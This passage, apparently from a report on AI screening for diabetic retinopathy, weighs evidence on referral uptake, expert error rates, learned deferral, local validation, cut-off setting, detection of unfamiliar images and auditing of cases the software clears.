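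Detecting disease also does little for patients who never see a specialist. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) followed 64 patients referred from a rural health centre in Punjab. Of the 28 they reached by telephone, 9 had seen an ophthalmologist as advised, and 11 said they had not gone because of the harvest.

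Automated screening can improve attendance at referral appointments, partly because patients get their result on the spot. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six comparative studies and found attendance about 24 percentage points higher with AI, although the effect varied widely and several programmes had also added reminders or scheduling calls. The cleanest comparison was a randomised trial in Rwanda, where 51.5% of patients attended after an immediate result and 39.6% after a delayed one. Sending images to an expert when the model is uncertain might weaken this advantage, since those patients have to wait for the expert's reading.

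Neither these field studies nor the six that Leigh and colleagues pooled tested referral based on Bayesian uncertainty. The systems in that review output a disease grade or a yes-or-no referral, usually with a note on whether the image was gradable. The evidence for Bayesian referral still comes from simulations with stored photographs.

### When the expert is wrong

Referral reduces total errors only if experts make fewer errors on the referred images than the software would have made. The simulations did not test this. On EyePACS, the dropout model made about 3,330 errors on the more uncertain half of the images, an error rate of 15.6%. If experts got 10% of those images wrong, they would make about 2,130 errors, and referral would prevent about 1,200 errors instead of the 3,330 it would prevent if experts made none.

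An error rate of 10% is plausible for difficult images. In the Danish study, two ophthalmologists gave the same grade to 92.8% of the images, but most of the eyes were healthy, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.52. For 5.2% of the images, they disagreed about whether any retinopathy was present. Uncertain images tend to lie near a boundary between grades, where disagreement is probably more common. Krogh and colleagues left the disputed images out of their accuracy figures, as many studies do, which removed some of the cases that a referral system is meant to handle.

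Sometimes a photograph doesn't show enough to detect disease. When an ophthalmologist in the German study read the undilated photographs, sensitivity for referable disease was 78% and specificity was 99%, measured against an examination with dilated pupils. Some of the missed lesions may have been outside the picture or too blurred to see, and a second expert would not find those in the same photograph. Leibig and colleagues allowed for this by suggesting that patients with uncertain results could have further screening tests or go directly to a specialist. Either option costs more than a second reading.

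The graders who read images first in English screening also miss some advanced disease. Rudnicka and colleagues found that, across two London programmes between 2014 and 2022, these graders recognised 5,567 of 5,773 cases of active proliferative retinopathy as referable. Their sensitivity fell from 99.4% in patients under 30 to 91.7% in those 75 or over. These figures may overstate the graders' sensitivity, because most visits that they mark as free of disease get no second reading.

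### Learning when to defer

Ordinary uncertainty-based referral ignores how good the expert is at a particular kind of image. A system that learns when to defer estimates this as well. For a photograph x, it refers when

P(expert right | x) − P(software right | x) > c

where c is the cost of a reading, expressed as the gain in accuracy needed to justify it.

Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about a photograph of an eye on the border between mild and moderate disease, and an expert has a 65% chance. For a second photograph, which shows an unusual but obvious haemorrhage, the software has an 85% chance and an expert 98%. Referral by uncertainty sends the first photograph to the expert because the software is less certain about it, which lowers the expected accuracy for that photograph by 5 percentage points. Learned deferral sends the second because the expert is more likely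 than the software to be right about it, which raises the expected accuracy by 13 points.

To train such a system, a developer needs the photograph, the clinician's reading and a correct grade that does not depend on that reading. Routine English records often lack an independent grade. When the first grader finds no disease and nobody checks that reading, it becomes the final grade. A system trained on such records would learn that first graders almost never miss disease.

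Dataset shift is a problem here too, because both probabilities are estimated from past data. A new camera can make the software's estimate wrong, and new graders can make the other estimate wrong. None of the field studies above tested learned deferral, so it has less practical support in retinopathy screening than simpler safeguards.

### Checking the system locally

The most informative safeguard is to grade some of the new clinic's photographs and compare the results with the software's. Before choosing a product for the Punjab health centre, Duggal and colleagues tested three on 250 patients from the region. One classified 446 of 500 eyes as diseased, while the reference grader found disease in 133. This small local test was enough to show that the product's false positives would have overwhelmed a clinic. The product they chose had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%.

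Measuring sensitivity precisely takes many more patients. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a clinic needs about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 diseased patients.

At the London rate of referable disease, that means grading about 1,140 visits. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) found 25 referable cases among 1,051 patients in a hospital in northern Italy. At that rate, it would mean grading about 5,800 visits.

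The Italian software flagged 26% of patients and caught all 25 cases, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 86%. The software is a version of Retmarker, which missed about 130 of 3,881 cases of moderate-to-severe disease in London. The versions may differ, but a system with the London miss rate would catch all 25 cases more than 40% of the time.

A local test of uncertainty needs still more images, because the errors that matter are among the most certain predictions. It should report missed cases and false alarms separately at the threshold the clinic plans to use. Mardhani's RETFound layer, which worked well on APTOS but failed on DDR, would not have passed even a modest test of this kind.

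### Moving the threshold

If the software outputs a continuous score, a clinic can use the same labelled patients to choose its own cut-off. Poschkamp and colleagues did this with RetCAD, the second product they tested. At the manufacturer's setting, it missed 80 patients with referable disease. A much lower cut-off reduced this to 15 but raised the number of patients needing an ophthalmologist from 369 to 766. Each additional case found therefore required about six more examinations, which seems reasonable in a specialist centre where about 18% of patients had referable disease. A general screening population would require more examinations per additional case.

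The cut-off appears to have been chosen and evaluated on the same patients, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

Some products allow no adjustment. The Italian system outputs only "suspected" or "not suspected", at a setting the hospital cannot change. A programme that wants to use uncertainty, or just set its own cut-off, has to secure access to the underlying scores when it buys the software.

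Moving an uncertainty threshold to restore the intended referral rate requires no new grades, but on APTOS dropout would still have ranked errors poorly.

### Detecting bad photographs and unfamiliar ones

A separate quality check helped in Sulman and colleagues' corruption tests, but the clinical studies show that its settings also need local testing. Among the same German patients, IDx-DR rejected 25.5% and RetCAD advised rejecting images from 7%. In Punjab, the software recognised only 8% of the eyes that human graders called ungradable, and 42% of those eyes had cataracts.

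Predictive entropy mostly failed to detect the change of country, so a clinic that wants warning of an unfamiliar camera or population would need a detector built for that purpose, such as the autoencoder that Leibig and colleagues tried. Nobody in the field studies tested such a detector in routine use. Even with one, the clinic would need labelled photographs to find out whether the model's errors had changed.

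The referral rate is a warning sign that any clinic can easily monitor. If a threshold should refer 20% of images but refers only 10% of the first 500, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the standard error is under 2 percentage points. The new patients may have clearer photographs or less borderline disease, but a drop that large is still a good reason to grade a sample of images before relying on the software.

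### Auditing the confident cases

An audit takes a random sample of the cases that the software decided alone and has experts read them. Without one, clinics discover confident errors only when a patient returns with worse disease. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports such an audit of Google's ARDA system, in which American ophthalmologists regraded a sample of about 1% of patients from 45 sites. Among 3,941 patients with gradable photographs, 146 had severe or proliferative disease. ARDA graded a few of these as only moderate, which still qualifies for referral, so it would have referred all 146. The accuracy figures exclude another 596 patients whose photographs were ungradable.

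The English practice of rechecking 10% of negatives can also be applied to software. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Retinal Physician, 2026) describes an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes that did this. With EyeArt's London figures, the software would clear about 103,770 visits. A 10% audit would require 10,380 readings and find about 44 of the 440 missed cases. That is enough to measure the miss rate well, but the remaining missed cases would go undetected.

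A small or new site needs to audit a larger share of its cleared patients at first. If an audit of n cleared patients finds no missed disease, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 readings. Each site also needs its own sample of the cases the model was confident about, because a pooled national sample might include only a handful from a clinic with a new camera.

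Human review of every negative would catch many more errors. With EyeArt, graders would read about 235 negatives to find each missed referable case and more than 8,000 to find each missed proliferative one. With MONA, which clears more visits and misses more disease, they would read about 40 for each missed referable case. But reviewing every negative removes the labour saving that justified the software. Full review makes most sense as a temporary measure in the first weeks at a new site or after a change of camera, when the readings also provide labels for local validation.

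### Should software decide the confident cases?

The argument for automated triage is mainly that it saves labour. English programmes grade more than 12 million images a year. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scotland already uses software to separate gradable visits without retinopathy from those that need manual grading. Retinal Physician reports an estimate that a newer system could cut manual grading there to about 44% of visits. In Singapore, a partly automated model could save $15 per patient compared with human grading, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025).

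Most of the missed cases are also not urgent. Among 18,887 London visits with referable disease and good eyesight, each of the eight systems missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent referral. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the software did at least as well as first graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. That conclusion depends on which first-grader decision the software is compared with. First graders called 95.8% of proliferative cases referable, but they marked some retinopathy in 98.4%, which is enough to send a visit to a second grader. Only three of the eight systems flagged a larger share.

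The counterargument is that these figures come from systems tested on the population in question, so they are weak evidence of how confident a network will be after a shift. On APTOS, dropout's confident errors rose sixfold while its uncertainty fell.

Confident positives and confident all-clears do not need the same checks. If human graders check every positive, as they do in England, software acts alone only when it clears someone. This arrangement would catch the confident errors on APTOS, which were probably false alarms, but not confident all-clears like those Mardhani found on DDR.

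If humans already read every positive, also sending them the uncertain negatives has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. A Bayesian network would then be worth using only if it missed fewer cases than an ordinary network for the same number of human readings. Rudnicka and colleagues' data would suit this test because they include every visit over two years and the graders' final decisions.

On present evidence, automatic all-clears are defensible where a screening programme has validated the software on its own patients, sends ungradable photographs to a human and keeps auditing the cases the software clears. An uncertainty threshold set in another country does not justify automatic all-clears, whichever Bayesian method produced it.
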